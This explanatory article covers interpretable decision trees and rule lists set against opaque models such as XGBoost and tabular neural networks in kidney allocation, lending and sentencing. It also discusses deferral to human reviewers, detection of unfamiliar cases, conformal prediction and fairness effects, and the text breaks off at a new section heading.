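When both models decided and agreed, the readable rules were almost as accurate as XGBoost. They were much less accurate than XGBoost when only one model decided. This is partly because accuracy counts a needless bypass as a full error, while the system counts it as half. But XGBoost also did better on these kidneys under the study's own weighting of errors. It was more accurate on the deferred kidneys than on those that only one model decided, so the system decided some cases that were harder than the ones it deferred.

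The researchers also tested a stricter version that decides only when both models agree. It defers 20.6% of kidneys, and its average cost is 3.1% above XGBoost's, compared with 9.1% for the less strict version. The improvement comes from letting XGBoost decide more cases, and the study can't show whether human reviewers would do as well.

The test kidneys come from the same years as the training data, which probably makes the results look better than they would be on new kidneys. The early-match rate fell from 72% in 2016–2019 to 58% in 2023–2025, and the tree uses the year of recovery in some of its questions. The leaf with the interval from 0.499 to 0.663 covers only kidneys recovered up to 2019, so anyone who reads the rule can see that no new kidney can reach it. In October 2024 OPTN also removed the donor's race and hepatitis C status from the KDPI formula, as *Impact of the 2024 Organ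 Procurement and Transplantation Network Kidney Donor Profile* (2026) describes, so thresholds learned mainly from older scores may no longer fit.

### How many kidneys could it save?

Of the 2,738 discarded kidneys in the test set with a KDPI below 85%, the system flagged 1,920 (70.1%) for out-of-sequence placement, and XGBoost flagged 75.9%. Pollack and colleagues estimate from this that the system could have flagged about 3,700 of the 8,418 kidneys that went unused in 2023. This is an upper limit on the number saved, because the study doesn't model where a flagged kidney would go or whether any centre would accept it.

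The system would also have sent about 2,400 test kidneys out of sequence even though they had matched early on the list. The published error rates imply that it would have sent about 37% of all test kidneys out of sequence. OPTN wants to limit out-of-sequence allocation to "rare, well-justified, and transparent exceptions", which would require a much higher β.

### Checking the rules against medical research

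The labels record which kidneys transplant centres accepted, which may differ from those they should have accepted. If centres refuse good kidneys out of habit, the rules will reproduce that habit. To look for such cases, the researchers had an AI agent based on GPT-6 compare the rules with medical literature. This is practical because the rules are readable and number only 113 (35 groups of tree leaves and 78 rules from the forest), compared with 21,574 test kidneys.

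The agent chose 20 sources and recommended keeping 62 rules, referring 43 to physicians and considering the opposite action for eight. All eight currently send kidneys out of sequence, and the agent proposed keeping those kidneys on the list. One of these rules covers kidneys with a good KDPI but very high creatinine, from donors whose recorded cause of death was not lack of oxygen. Only 16% to 53% of such kidneys match early. The agent cited research finding that kidneys with a sudden injury, which raises creatinine, often lasted as long after transplant as other kidneys.

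That research doesn't justify the reversal on its own, because it concerns how well selected kidneys work after transplant, while the system predicts whether centres will accept them. If centres keep refusing good kidneys, leaving those kidneys on the list makes waste more likely. When discussing a similar rule, the researchers acknowledge that the change would make sense only if centres also changed their behaviour.

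The audit was also loose. The researchers had told the agent to prioritise rules about high creatinine, so it's unsurprising that six of the eight proposed reversals concern kidney injury. The agent wrote its own criteria and used a script to assign verdicts to most rules by group. No clinician has validated the results. If an organisation adopted them, another 2,710 test kidneys would need individual review, raising the share that people must decide from 6.5% to 19.0%.

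### A rule written by hand

Readable rules for this decision don't have to come from a learning program. Minutes from OPTN (2025) describe one that its kidney committee voted to submit for public comment. Procurement staff would first offer the kidney to priority groups, such as children and medically urgent patients nearby. If those offers failed, they could speed up placement when the kidney had been cold for six hours or the donor had at least two of these traits:

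- high blood pressure for more than five years
- diabetes for more than five years
- age 60 or over
- death by the stopping of the heart and circulation
- more than 10% scarring of the kidney's filters in biopsies of both kidneys

Centres would then have an hour to respond, and the kidney would go to the highest-ranked patient whose centre wanted it. This rule keeps some of the list's order, whereas Pollack and colleagues do not specify who should receive a kidney once it is out of sequence.

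According to later minutes from OPTN (2025), 63.9% of kidneys from donors with at least two of the traits went unused in 2023, compared with 27.9% overall. The federal agency that oversees OPTN still objected that the criteria were too broad. It also doubted that anyone could audit the six-hour condition, because the records don't reliably show how long a kidney had been cold when staff first offered it out of sequence. Committee members defended the criteria as deliberately broad but supported electronic timestamps for offers. The pathway was still in development in April 2026, and the kidney study did not test its learned rules against it.

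## How much accuracy does a readable model give up?

The number of people a readable tree wrongly refuses depends partly on how much accuracy it gives up. The best-known evidence comes from a 2017 study of rearrests and a 2018 credit-scoring challenge.

### COMPAS and the FICO challenge

*Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data* (2017) compares COMPAS, the secret score in the Rodríguez case, with CORELS, a program that searches for the best short list of if-then rules. The task was to predict which defendants in ProPublica's records would be arrested again within two years. Rudin's 2018 paper prints one of the CORELS lists:

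1. If the person is male and aged 18 to 20, predict an arrest.
2. Otherwise, if the person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict an arrest.
3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict an arrest.

Everyone else gets the prediction "no arrest". A rule list works like a lopsided tree in which every "yes" leads straight to a decision. *Learning Fair Rule Lists* (2019) explains that rule lists can express more than trees of the same size because one rule can combine several conditions.

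Over ten splits of the data, the CORELS lists correctly predicted an average of 66.5% of the test cases. COMPAS correctly predicted 66.0%, counting a score of 5 or more out of 10 as a predicted arrest. Accuracy varied by almost two percentage points between splits, so the half-point difference is too small to favor either model.

COMPAS was also a weak benchmark. CORELS and COMPAS were both wrong about a third of the time, and both wrongly predicted arrest much more often for Black people than for white people. CORELS had the advantage of learning from the same set of records, while COMPAS was an existing product, and reducing its ten-point scale to two categories discards some information. The result is strong evidence that courts gained little accuracy from the secrecy of COMPAS.

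The credit challenge, unlike the COMPAS comparison, included neural networks. FICO, the company behind the main American credit score, released data on about 10,000 applications for home equity lines of credit, which are loans secured on the borrower's home. Entrants had 23 columns of data to predict whether a borrower would fall at least 90 days behind on payments within two years. About half of the borrowers did.

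*A Holistic Approach to Interpretability in Financial Lending* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2021) describes an entry that won FICO's recognition award. The model sorts the columns into ten groups, such as late payments and length of credit history. It adds up points within each group to estimate risk, then takes a weighted sum of the ten estimates to get the final risk. The researchers also constrained the model so that, for instance, a longer credit history could never raise someone's estimated risk.

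They tested every rival on the original columns and again on yes-or-no columns that they had prepared, such as "48 months or less on file":

| Model | Accuracy on prepared columns | Accuracy on original columns |
|---|---|---|
| Readable points model | 73.8% | Not tested |
| XGBoost | 73.2% | 70.9% |
| Best of six neural networks | 73.1% | 69.9% |
| Greedy decision tree | 71.2% | 70.2% |

The readable model that matched the best opaque ones was a points model, not a tree. Its accuracy differed from theirs by less than the variation between splits, which was again about two points. The greedy tree was 2.6 points less accurate than the points model, a statistically significant difference. Preparing the columns raised XGBoost's accuracy by 2.3 points, while choosing between XGBoost and the points model changed accuracy by only 0.6 points.

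### One tree against boosted trees

Programs now find better trees than the greedy one in that table. *Multistage Defer Trees for Hybrid Interpretability* compares XGBoost with a single, carefully optimised tree that has to decide every case. It also tests sequences of small trees that may defer up to a quarter of cases to XGBoost. These are six of the 17 datasets for which it lists results, with accuracy averaged over five splits:

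| Task | One tree | XGBoost | Gap in points | Trees deferring up to 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy-ageing poll | 80.28% | 80.00% | −0.28 | 80.28% |
| Home equity credit lines (FICO's data) | 70.52% | 71.16% | 0.64 | 70.56% |
| Income above $50,000 | 85.98% | 87.01% | 1.03 | 86.67% |
| Phishing websites | 95.28% | 97.33% | 2.05 | 97.28% |
| Spam email | 92.54% | 95.28% | 2.74 | 95.00% |
| Wine quality | 83.40% | 88.64% | 5.24 | 87.88% |

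Across all 17 datasets, the tree scores an average of 1.8 points below XGBoost. The gap is below one point on six datasets and above two points on another six, with a maximum of 6.6. The kidney study's gap of 2.7 points between its tree and XGBoost is larger than most of these.

The same gap in accuracy is a larger relative increase in errors when errors are rare. On phishing websites, the tree's error rate is only about two percentage points higher than XGBoost's (4.72% against 2.67%), but it makes 77% more errors. On credit lines, it makes about 2% more errors than XGBoost.

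Deferral closes most of the larger gaps. On the wine dataset, sending up to a quarter of cases to XGBoost cuts the shortfall from 5.2 points to 0.8. To get within two points of XGBoost on all 25 datasets in the study, the sequences of trees have to defer about 40% of cases on the hardest datasets. That leaves a large share of decisions that nobody can read, though the older methods in the comparison would have to defer most cases to do as well.

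On the credit lines, deferring cases to XGBoost improves accuracy by only 0.04 points, because XGBoost is hardly more accurate than the tree. A loan officer with the applicant's papers might do better, but no person decided any cases in this experiment.

Other readable models can come closer to boosted trees than a single tree does. Krishnamoorthy (2026), in *Complexity-Budgeted, Interaction-Aware Interpretable Model for Tabular Data*, tested a model that adds up a limited number of patterns. Its average AUC was within 1.4 points of that of tuned boosted trees, with roughly 14 to 28 times fewer components. AUC is the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen defaulter as riskier than a randomly chosen borrower who repaid, which is different from the share of correct decisions. Sixteen of the 40 datasets were artificial and tested how well a model handles pairs of facts that matter only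 in combination, which this model was designed to do.

A third kind of readable model, the explainable boosting machine (EBM), did slightly better still. It fits a curve for each column and a grid for selected pairs of columns, then adds up each person's values from them. Anyone can inspect a single curve, but the full model needs far larger lookup tables than Krishnamoorthy's. An analyst with a screen may call that readable, but an applicant checking her refusal by hand probably wouldn't.

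The largest study of readable models, *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026), compared 16 readable methods on 216 real datasets. It included no opaque models, so it doesn't measure how much accuracy readable models give up. EBMs and methods that search for a formula were usually best at predicting a number, such as a price. For choosing between two outcomes, such as default and repayment, no method was consistently best, and the size and shape of the dataset didn't help predict which method would be. A lender who tries only one kind of readable model could therefore overestimate how much accuracy is lost by using a readable model.

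### Why noise favours simple models

Breiman called the existence of many equally good models the "Rashomon effect". Rudin attributes the effect to noise in the outcomes and uses it to argue that these models probably include a simple one.

When data are noisy, a complex model partly fits the noise and so does worse on new cases. Analysts respond by using simpler models, and a larger share of those perform about equally well. If the set of good models is large enough to contain all the models similar to some complex model, it probably includes a simpler one that makes nearly the same predictions.

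A simple model can match a complex one's accuracy only if there is enough noise and the class of simple models can imitate the complex ones. Credit scoring seems to meet both conditions. Rudin quotes Bruce Hoadley, who designed credit scores at Fair Isaac (now FICO) and replied to Breiman in 2001. Hoadley had found that models with 27 to 36 characteristics performed equally well on test data, and his points-based scorecard slightly outperformed a colleague's neural network with 2,000 weights. Rudin thinks such results are the norm, though Breiman thought this one was an exception.

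Results on the 17 datasets partly support her claim. On the three where XGBoost is least accurate (63%, 71% and 80%), the tree trails by at most 0.7 points. But the two largest gaps are on datasets where XGBoost reaches only 83% and 89%. Even if its remaining errors there are noise, it finds patterns that the tree misses. A lender whose complex model has a mediocre score therefore still has to test a simple one to know whether it does as well.

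Small trees often fail the second condition. Suppose an applicant is a bad risk if at least five of ten warning signs are present. A points model needs only ten weights and a cut-off. A tree has to check the signs one at a time until five are found or five are no longer possible, so it needs 462 leaves, one for each possible sequence of answers. This may partly explain why the points model beat the tree on FICO's data. A tree is better suited to rules with exceptions, such as a missed payment that matters only for people with short records.

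The Rashomon effect also means that equally accurate models can approve different applicants, so a lender that picks the most readable one is also choosing whom to refuse. Two models that are each wrong about 29% of people could disagree about as many as 58% of them if they never make the same mistake, though the mistakes of real models overlap much more than that.

Rudin adds that readable models help people find problems in the data, a benefit that tests on fixed datasets miss. From 2007 she worked on predicting fires and explosions in New York's manholes, using records that went back to the 1880s. Complex methods did no better than logistic regression, a weighted sum of facts. Power engineers could read the logistic regression model and point out problems in the data, and she says this made the whole project more accurate.

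### Neural networks built for tables

Most of these studies use boosted trees as the opaque model, because for years boosted trees predicted better on tabular data than neural networks did. That has changed since about 2025, with new networks trained in advance on millions of artificial tables. A lender, for example, can give such a network its past cases together with a new applicant's data and get a prediction without further training. TabPFN, from Prior Labs, was the first well-known example.

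The main test for these systems is TabArena, a collection of 51 datasets chosen from more than a thousand. Prior Labs reports in *TabPFN-3* (2026) that its latest model, TabPFN-3, beats tuned boosted trees in about 80% of comparisons on TabArena. A later paper from Google Research, *TabFM* (Kong, Ilan and colleagues, 2026), rates 67 methods using Elo, the system used to rank chess players. On classification tasks, Google's network scores 1,769 and TabPFN-3 scores 1,642, on a scale that sets an ordinary random forest at 1,000. Google's best system, which also uses a language model to design new columns for each dataset, scores 1,941. No boosted-tree program is in the top twelve on its own, although some of the combined systems in the top twelve include boosted trees.

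Elo measures how often one method beats another, but not by how much. A lead of 127 points means winning about two-thirds of the time. Kong and colleagues also report improvability, the average share of a method's error that would disappear if the user switched to the best method for each dataset. For TabPFN-3 on classification, it is 12%. For yes-or-no outcomes, TabArena scores methods by AUC, as *Position* (2026) describes, so "error" here means the distance from a perfect ranking. If TabPFN-3 had an AUC of 0.80 on some task, a typical improvement would raise it to about 0.82. These figures can't be used to calculate how many more applicants would get the right decision.

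TabArena also doesn't measure how much accuracy a single decision tree gives up. Judging by the list in *Explaining Tabular Foundation Model Differences Through Meta-Features* (2026), its methods include EBMs and logistic regression but no single decision tree. Since the best networks now beat boosted trees, a single tree probably trails those networks by more than the 1.8 points in the comparison with XGBoost, but the size of the difference is unknown.

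Results were more mixed in *OmniTabBench* (Jiang, Cao and colleagues, 2026), a much larger test that compared three kinds of model on 1,815 datasets. Boosted trees did best on 31.6% of them, conventional neural networks on 33.9%, and TabPFN on 34.5%. Boosted trees tended to win when the columns had lopsided distributions, as incomes and debts often do. The researchers used an older version of TabPFN and tuned none of the models, so these figures understate what the newest networks can do. They also found that rankings swing widely when a test has fewer than 50 datasets, so small differences on TabArena, which has 51, may not mean much.

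These networks may also be more fragile than their scores suggest. *A Comparative Framework for Evaluating Foundation Models on Tabular Data* (2026), an audit aimed at healthcare, cites a benchmark in which the same older version of TabPFN was of limited use when the available columns changed. A hospital could face this problem if it stopped recording a test result.

In 2025 Rudin wrote that neural networks "haven't made a dent" on many noisy problems and could not make one. The newer results make that claim hard to defend for tabular data in general, but they are consistent with her weaker claim that the gains on noisy data are small.

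Some researchers are trying to make the new networks partly readable. In *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression*, Miftachov, Charron and Valentin (2026) replaced the last step of one network with a weighted average of past outcomes. The modified network performed about as well as the opaque versions on 55 datasets. An applicant refused a loan could see which past borrowers counted most against her. She still couldn't see why they were rated as similar to her, because the network computes similarity in its opaque layers.

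### Images, speech and free text

A decision tree can only test values in columns, and raw images and recordings have no useful columns. A black-and-white scan of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels has a million columns, each holding one pixel's brightness. Testing whether a particular pixel is dark reveals nothing about cancer, because the same tumour could appear slightly further left in the next scan. A minute of speech recorded at 16,000 measurements per second has the same problem, with 960,000 columns. Neural networks learn to recognise a shape or a sound wherever it occurs.

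A mammogram may not settle whether a patient has cancer, so the outcome is partly unpredictable. But a model still has to recognise shapes to use the image at all, and a decision tree can't do that with a small set of questions about pixels, so Rudin's second condition isn't met.

Text is easier to turn into columns, but the conversion loses some information. The spam dataset consists mostly of counts of particular words and characters, and the tree is 2.7 points behind XGBoost on it. Counts ignore word order, so they can't distinguish a borrower who "paid late but never missed" from one who "missed but never paid late". Prior Labs tested 50 datasets that each had at least one column of text, and the version of TabPFN-3 that reads text clearly outperformed models that could use only the numbers and categories.

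A lender can combine the two approaches by having a neural network extract facts from the nurse's contract, such as "permanent job: yes", which the tree then uses like any other input. The nurse can't follow how the network produced that answer, but she can see it and correct it if it is wrong. This works when a few named facts capture what matters in the document. It works much less well for a scan, where the patient can't tell whether "irregular mass: no" is right.

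### What one percentage point means for people

A tree that is one percentage point less accurate than a neural network makes 10,000 more errors per million decisions. The 0.64-point gap on FICO's data would mean 6,400 more errors, and the 5.24-point gap on the wine data would mean 52,400. In lending, some errors are loans to people who default, and others are refusals of people who would have repaid. Accuracy counts both kinds equally, regardless of how much they harm the lender or the applicant.

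A lender could easily miss a gap of this size. If it tests a model on 2,000 past cases, a fifth of a dataset like FICO's, and the model classifies about 70% of them correctly, the standard error of that figure is √(0.7 × 0.3 / 2,000), or about one percentage point. Two models could appear to tie in such a test and still differ by thousands of wrong decisions when used on a million people.

Escalation could make up the difference. If the tree sends 12% of a million applicants to officers, the officers decide 120,000 cases. To remove 10,000 errors, their error rate on those cases has to be 8.3 percentage points lower than the tree's would have been. For example, if the tree would have been wrong about 30% of these applicants, the officers can be wrong about no more than 21.7%.

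## Which people does the system hand over, and which does it misjudge?

Escalation can make up for a tree's lost accuracy only if the tree sends the right people to the officer. A lender can have three different reasons to doubt a decision:

- Similar people have had different outcomes. Of the 200 past borrowers with short credit records and no missed payments, 60 defaulted and 140 repaid, and nothing in the tree explains the difference.
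- The records hold too few similar people to give a reliable error rate.
- The applicant is unlike anyone in the records, so no past outcome is a good guide.

A leaf's error rate measures how mixed its outcomes are, and the confidence interval in the kidney system shows when a leaf has too few cases. Neither measures whether an applicant is an outlier. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (2021), a survey of models that can refuse cases, treats outliers as a separate problem and calls refusing them "novelty rejection".

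### Why an unfamiliar applicant gets a confident answer

Suppose all the lender's past loans were between $1,000 and $40,000. A man who has just sold a business asks for $3 million. He has a long credit record with no missed payments, so he lands on the leaf where 4 of 200 past borrowers defaulted. The tree estimates his risk of default at 2%, the same as for a teacher who wants $5,000.

*Deep discriminative to kernel generative modeling* (Dey, LeVine and colleagues, 2022) explains why this happens. A tree assigns every possible applicant to a leaf, including kinds of applicant the lender has never seen. The regions at the edge of the data have no outer limit, so a leaf for "income above $80,000" covers both $81,000 and $81 million, and everyone in it gets the same probability. A confidence interval doesn't help, because it depends only on the past cases in the leaf. It narrows as more ordinary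 borrowers join the leaf, which makes the tree's prediction for the businessman look even more certain. The nurse's case reached an officer because the tree tests the length of an applicant's credit record, but it doesn't test the size of the loan.

People unlike those in the training data may still get uncertain answers if they land on a leaf with mixed outcomes. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Measures for Ordinal Classification through Binary Reduction* (2025) suggests that this is common in boosted trees. The uncertainty is a matter of luck, though, since the mix reflects what happened to other people.

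Neural networks can be even more confident. Many use a function called ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. A ReLU network divides the possible inputs into a finite number of regions, and within each region its score is a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant. In *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved that the network's confidence in one outcome approaches 100% as all of a case's inputs are multiplied by an ever larger number. The case eventually enters an outermost region and never leaves it, and from then on the gap between the scores for the possible outcomes grows at a constant rate.

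For example, suppose a network converts a score s into a probability of repayment of 1/(1 + e<sup>−s</sup>), and s is 2 at an income of $100,000, the highest in the records, and rises by 1 for each further $100,000. The network then gives an 88% chance of repayment at $100,000 and a 99.998% chance at $1 million. A tree would at least have given the same probability at both incomes. Hein and colleagues point out that rejecting cases with uncertain outputs can't catch these errors. A lender that sends an officer only the applicants with middling probabilities would never send the one earning $1 million.

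The proof covers almost every direction away from the data, under a mild condition on the network's weights, but it requires inputs that can grow without limit. Incomes nearly meet that requirement, but yes-or-no answers and pixel brightness do not. The proof also doesn't apply to the nurse, whose income and credit record are each within the usual range, even if the combination is rare. Some neural networks don't have this fault. Hein and colleagues show that radial basis function networks, which compare a case with stored examples, approach even odds far from the data. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) describes how to fix ReLU networks by adding an output class that comes to dominate the real ones as a case moves away from the training data.

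Recent tests of whether the problem persists have had mixed results. In *Calibrated and uncertain?*, Grefsrud, Buanes and Blaser (2025) tested four neural-network methods that are supposed to report their own uncertainty. They trained the networks on artificial data with two columns, in which most cases lay within 20 or 30 units of the centre, then tested them on points 80 to 120 and 700 to 1,000 units away. All four methods estimated probabilities reasonably well near the training data. With ReLU, none reported consistently higher uncertainty far from the data, and most reported almost no uncertainty there. Two older statistical methods did better, including the Gaussian process, which bases its predictions on how similar a new case is to past ones. The researchers warn against generalising beyond their three artificial datasets.

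*TabPFN* (2025) found the reverse when it compared the network of that name with a Gaussian process at predicting numbers outside the range of the training data. The Gaussian process gave ranges that should have contained the true value 95% of the time, but they did so less than 72% of the time when the true relationship was a straight line and less than 9% when it was a simple curve. TabPFN gave wider ranges that contained the true value much more often.

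Lower confidence is useful only if it picks out the right cases. Wu, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *CCD*, tested TabPFN on a dataset of gestures. Its median confidence was 98% for known kinds of gesture from familiar sources, 51% for the same kinds from new sources, and 76% for a kind of gesture missing from its data. Someone who reviewed the least confident predictions would therefore see known kinds of gesture from new sources first and miss many gestures of the unknown kind. The comparison with lending is loose because a loan has only two outcomes, but a lender could make the same mistake with ordinary borrowers from a new region.

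### Checks for unfamiliar people

The simplest remedy is a range check. For each leaf, the lender records the lowest and highest value of each column among past borrowers, and sends anyone outside those ranges to an officer. The businessman fails this check because no past loan was larger than $40,000, and he can read that reason. The nurse might pass, because some borrowers have had records as short as hers and others have had her income, even if nobody has had both.

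Range checks also produce false alarms when there are many columns. Suppose each of 150 columns has a range that leaves out one ordinary applicant in a thousand. If the columns are independent, 1 − 0.999<sup>150</sup>, or 14%, of ordinary applicants will fall outside at least one range.

A distance test uses the columns together to measure how far an applicant is from past cases. In *Uncertainty-Aware Extrapolation in Bayesian Oblique Trees* (2026), the tree compares a new case with the training cases that reached the same leaf, and the uncertainty grows with its distance from them. Dey and colleagues use a density test, which measures how many past cases lie nearby. They replace the constant probability in each region with bell-shaped curves fitted to the past cases, so the evidence for each outcome fades with distance. Far from the data, the estimate returns to the overall rate. For the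 lender, that rate is a 39% chance of default, which is uncertain enough to escalate under Chow's rule if the penalty for escalating is a fifth of the penalty for an error.

An applicant can resemble many past applicants and still be hard to predict, so the lender needs to check both the model's score and the amount of data on similar applicants. *Towards Safe Machine Learning for CPS* (2019) proposes accepting a classification only when both pass a threshold.

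However, somebody has to define distance, and the definition affects who gets a review. For example, they must decide whether a $10,000 difference in income is larger or smaller than a one-year difference in credit history. An applicant also can't easily check a distance calculated from 150 columns, so the hand-over rule becomes less readable than the tree.

Distance tests also flag harmless cases from new sources. On the gesture data, Wu and colleagues compared random cases of the missing kind with random cases of known kinds from new sources. A distance test rated the missing kind as stranger 87% of the time, while TabPFN's confidence did so only 18% of the time, far below the 50% expected by chance. But the distance test still rated known kinds from new sources as stranger than known kinds from familiar ones. To correct for this, the researchers hide one group of known sources at a time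 and measure how strange its ordinary cases look without it, which gives a reference for how harmless cases from new sources should score. Combining several distances with the model's confidence in this way beat 16 other detectors across 14 datasets. A lender could try the same idea by leaving out all borrowers from one region, then from another.

### What conformal prediction guarantees

Conformal prediction lets a lender choose an error rate in advance. *Classification with Reject Option* (2025) uses it to give error guarantees for models that can refuse cases. Suppose the lender chooses 10% and sets aside 999 past borrowers whose records it didn't use to train the model. The basic method has three steps:

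1. For each of these borrowers, calculate how surprising the true outcome was: 1 minus the probability that the model gave it. If the model gave someone an 80% chance of repaying and they repaid, the score is 0.2.
2. Sort the scores and take the 900th smallest as the limit.
3. For a new applicant, calculate the score that each outcome would have, and keep the outcomes that are within the limit.

If exactly one outcome remains, the model decides. Otherwise the case goes to an officer. Suppose the limit is 0.75. The nurse's leaf has a 30% default rate, so "repay" scores 0.30 and "default" scores 0.70. Both are within the limit, so her case goes to an officer. On the leaf with a 2% default rate, "default" scores 0.98, so only "repay" remains and the model decides.

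The method guarantees that the outcomes it keeps include the true one at least 90% of the time, however bad the model is, but this rate is an average over people. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) notes that the rate can be below 90% in one subgroup and above it in another. For example, if the kept outcomes include the true one for 874 of 950 settled residents (92%) and 26 of 50 recent arrivals (52%), the method still meets the guarantee because the total is 900 of 1,000 people.

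The nurse would prefer a 90% guarantee for someone exactly like her. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019) explain in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* that no method can give exact guarantees of this kind without assumptions about the data. *Conditional predictive inference with L<sup>k</sup>-coverage control* (2025) reports that, when predicting a number from continuous columns such as income, a method that tried to do so would need infinitely wide ranges. The lender can get a separate guarantee for a large group it defines beforehand, but it needs enough past cases from that group, and it has few from recent arrivals.

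The 90% includes the applicants the lender escalates, whose predictions always count as correct because they keep both outcomes. If the lender escalates 40% of applicants, all the errors fall on the other 60%, so the model could be wrong about 10/60, or 17%, of the applicants it decides on.

Finally, the guarantee assumes that new applicants come from the same population as the 999. *OmniPilot* (2026), which describes a tool for predicting computing speed, gives a small example of this kind of assumption failing. In five tests outside the range of the tool's earlier measurements, the conformal ranges missed the true speed every time, but a distance check flagged all five. Five tests are too few to establish an error rate, but they show why a lender shouldn't use conformal prediction alone to find outliers.

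### Do simple rules create inequity?

None of these checks can find someone who looks ordinary in every column but differs in a way the columns don't record. Others may stand out only in a column the tree doesn't use. Suppose a training programme admits applicants with at least a 60% chance of success. One leaf of its tree holds 100 applicants, of whom 50 would succeed, so the programme refuses them all. Twenty of them have already finished a similar course, which the tree doesn't take into account, and 18 of those 20 (90%) would succeed, compared with 32 (40%) of the other 80.

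If the tree included a question about earlier courses, the programme would admit the 20 and still refuse the 80. Wrong decisions would fall from 50 to 34, with 2 people wrongly admitted and 32 wrongly refused.

Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2018), in *Simplicity Creates Inequity*, turn this idea into a general argument against simple rules. In their model, an organisation ranks applicants and admits them from the top until it runs out of places. A simple rule gives everyone who shares certain features their average score, as a leaf does. Applicants with the same features have the same prospects whether or not they belong to a disadvantaged group, but the better the prospects that go with a set of features, the smaller that group's share of the applicants who have them.

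Kleinberg and Mullainathan call a rule more efficient if the people it admits have better prospects on average, and more equitable if more of them come from the disadvantaged group. They prove that for every simple rule there is a more complex one that is at least as good on both measures for any number of places, and strictly better on both for some numbers of places. A programme that chooses a simple rule because it is readable therefore gives up some equity as well as some efficiency.

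An extra question doesn't always help the disadvantaged group. Suppose the training programme already admits 100 people from other leaves, 30 of them disadvantaged, and the extra question admits 20 more. If 12 of the 20 are disadvantaged, the group's share rises from 30% to 35%. If only three are, the share falls to 27.5%, although three more disadvantaged people get in. If the programme has only 100 places, the 20 displace other people, and the group could end up with fewer places than before.

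Switching to the most accurate model doesn't necessarily help either, as an example from Kleinberg and Mullainathan shows. With illustrative numbers, suppose that only people with two particular traits do well, that the two groups are the same size, and that the traits are independent within each group:

| | Have the first trait | Have the second trait | Have both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advantaged group | 90% | 80% | 72% |
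| Disadvantaged group | 10% | 20% | 2% |

When a rule uses only the first trait, 10% of the people it admits are disadvantaged. A model that uses both traits starts by admitting people who have both, and only 2/74, or 2.7%, of them are disadvantaged. The rule that beats the simple one on both measures starts with disadvantaged people who have both traits, then admits everyone else who has the first. This rule is short enough to read, but it treats the groups differently, which the law may forbid for some groups. The theorem therefore gives no reason to expect a neural network to be fairer than a tree. A network whose data omit an important fact is also a simple rule in this sense.

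Kleinberg and Mullainathan's second result is that simplifying a rule can create an incentive to discriminate. An applicant's group adds no information for someone who knows whether the applicant has each of the two traits. But if they know only about the first trait, the group becomes informative, because the second trait is four times as common in the advantaged group. Using group membership would then make the rule more accurate and less equitable. The researchers compare this to a college that stops reading admissions essays. Disadvantaged students with excellent essays can no longer show them, and the college gains a reason to treat disadvantage as a sign of a weak essay.

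Agan and Starr ran a field experiment on American policies that stop employers from asking job applicants about criminal records. Racial gaps in callbacks grew after the policies took effect. One interpretation is that employers used race to guess what they could no longer ask.

Escalation only partly answers the inequity argument, because whether an exceptional person gets a review depends on who else is in the leaf. If the programme sends the whole leaf to an officer who asks about earlier courses, the officer can find the 20 by reviewing all 100 people. With the lender's 18% threshold for escalation, a leaf where half the refusals are wrong would go to the officer. But suppose the same 20 people share a leaf with 980 others, of whom 49 would succeed. Refusing everyone is wrong in only 6.7% of cases, so the tree refuses the whole leaf and the officer never sees the 20.

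If the programme's data already includes the missing fact, adding a question about it to the tree takes less work than escalation and is more reliable. Escalation is more useful for facts that aren't in the data, such as the nurse's credit history abroad.

### Does abstaining widen the gaps between groups?

Refusing to decide uncertain cases usually makes the remaining decisions more accurate, but some groups benefit much less than others. In *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) trained neural networks on five image and text datasets and let them abstain when their confidence was low. Average accuracy rose on all five. When the task was to judge whether one sentence follows from another, abstaining on half the cases raised accuracy from 65% to 75% for the group with the worst results and from 77% to 95% for the next-worst group,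 so the gap between them grew from 12 points to 20.

In a test on classifying hair colour in photographs, letting the network abstain more often lowered its accuracy for the group it classified least accurately. It was wrong about these people more often when it was more confident.

This can happen when a model relies on a clue that doesn't work for everyone. One of the five tasks was to find fluid around the lung in chest X-rays. Doctors often treat the condition with a chest tube, so a network can learn to look for the tube. An untreated patient has the fluid but no tube, so the network may confidently clear her. Abstaining removes only the cases the network is unsure about, so this error remains, even though she may need the diagnosis most. A decision tree that checks for the tube could make the same mistake, because most people without a tube don't have the condition.

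Jones and colleagues found that abstention worked better when they first trained the networks to be about equally accurate for every group. Abstention then improved accuracy for each group. This training requires data on which group each past case belongs to, which an organisation may not have.

A system can also escalate decisions that may be unfair, as well as those it is uncertain about, though this helps only if the human reviewers are fairer than the model. *Interpretable and Fair Mechanisms for Abstaining Classifiers* (2025) tests such a system on data about reoffending in Wisconsin. The system reduced the differences in error rates between demographic groups, and reduced them further when the researchers loosened the test for what counted as unfair.

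Abstention rates can be similar across groups. *Knowing When to Defer* (2025) studied models that predict how school pupils will answer maths questions. The models abstained on 19% to 22% of cases for each gender. The rate was higher for older pupils, at 22–29% in Years 9 to 11 compared with 15–18% in Years 5 to 8, probably because older pupils face harder questions. Similar abstention rates don't guarantee similar accuracy on the remaining cases, and they can hide differences within a group. *Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning* (2026) criticises existing methods for checking only broad categories.

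People whom the system escalates also have to wait. Suppose 50 of a lender's 1,000 applicants are recent arrivals, and the tree escalates 40 of them along with 80 of the other 950. It escalates 12% of applicants overall, but 80% of recent arrivals compared with about 8% of everyone else. If the review takes two weeks, most recent arrivals get a slower decision than most other applicants, even if the officer approves them all.

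According to *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025), women and people from racialised communities are likely to trigger more abstentions in some settings because they are underrepresented in the training data. In its example of criminal sentencing, a judge would decide more of their cases without the model's help, which could be better or worse for them depending on the judge. Jones and colleagues leave the harms of abstention to future work. To measure them, a lender would need to record each group's deferral rate, its waiting times and the officers' decisions.

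### A right to be an exception

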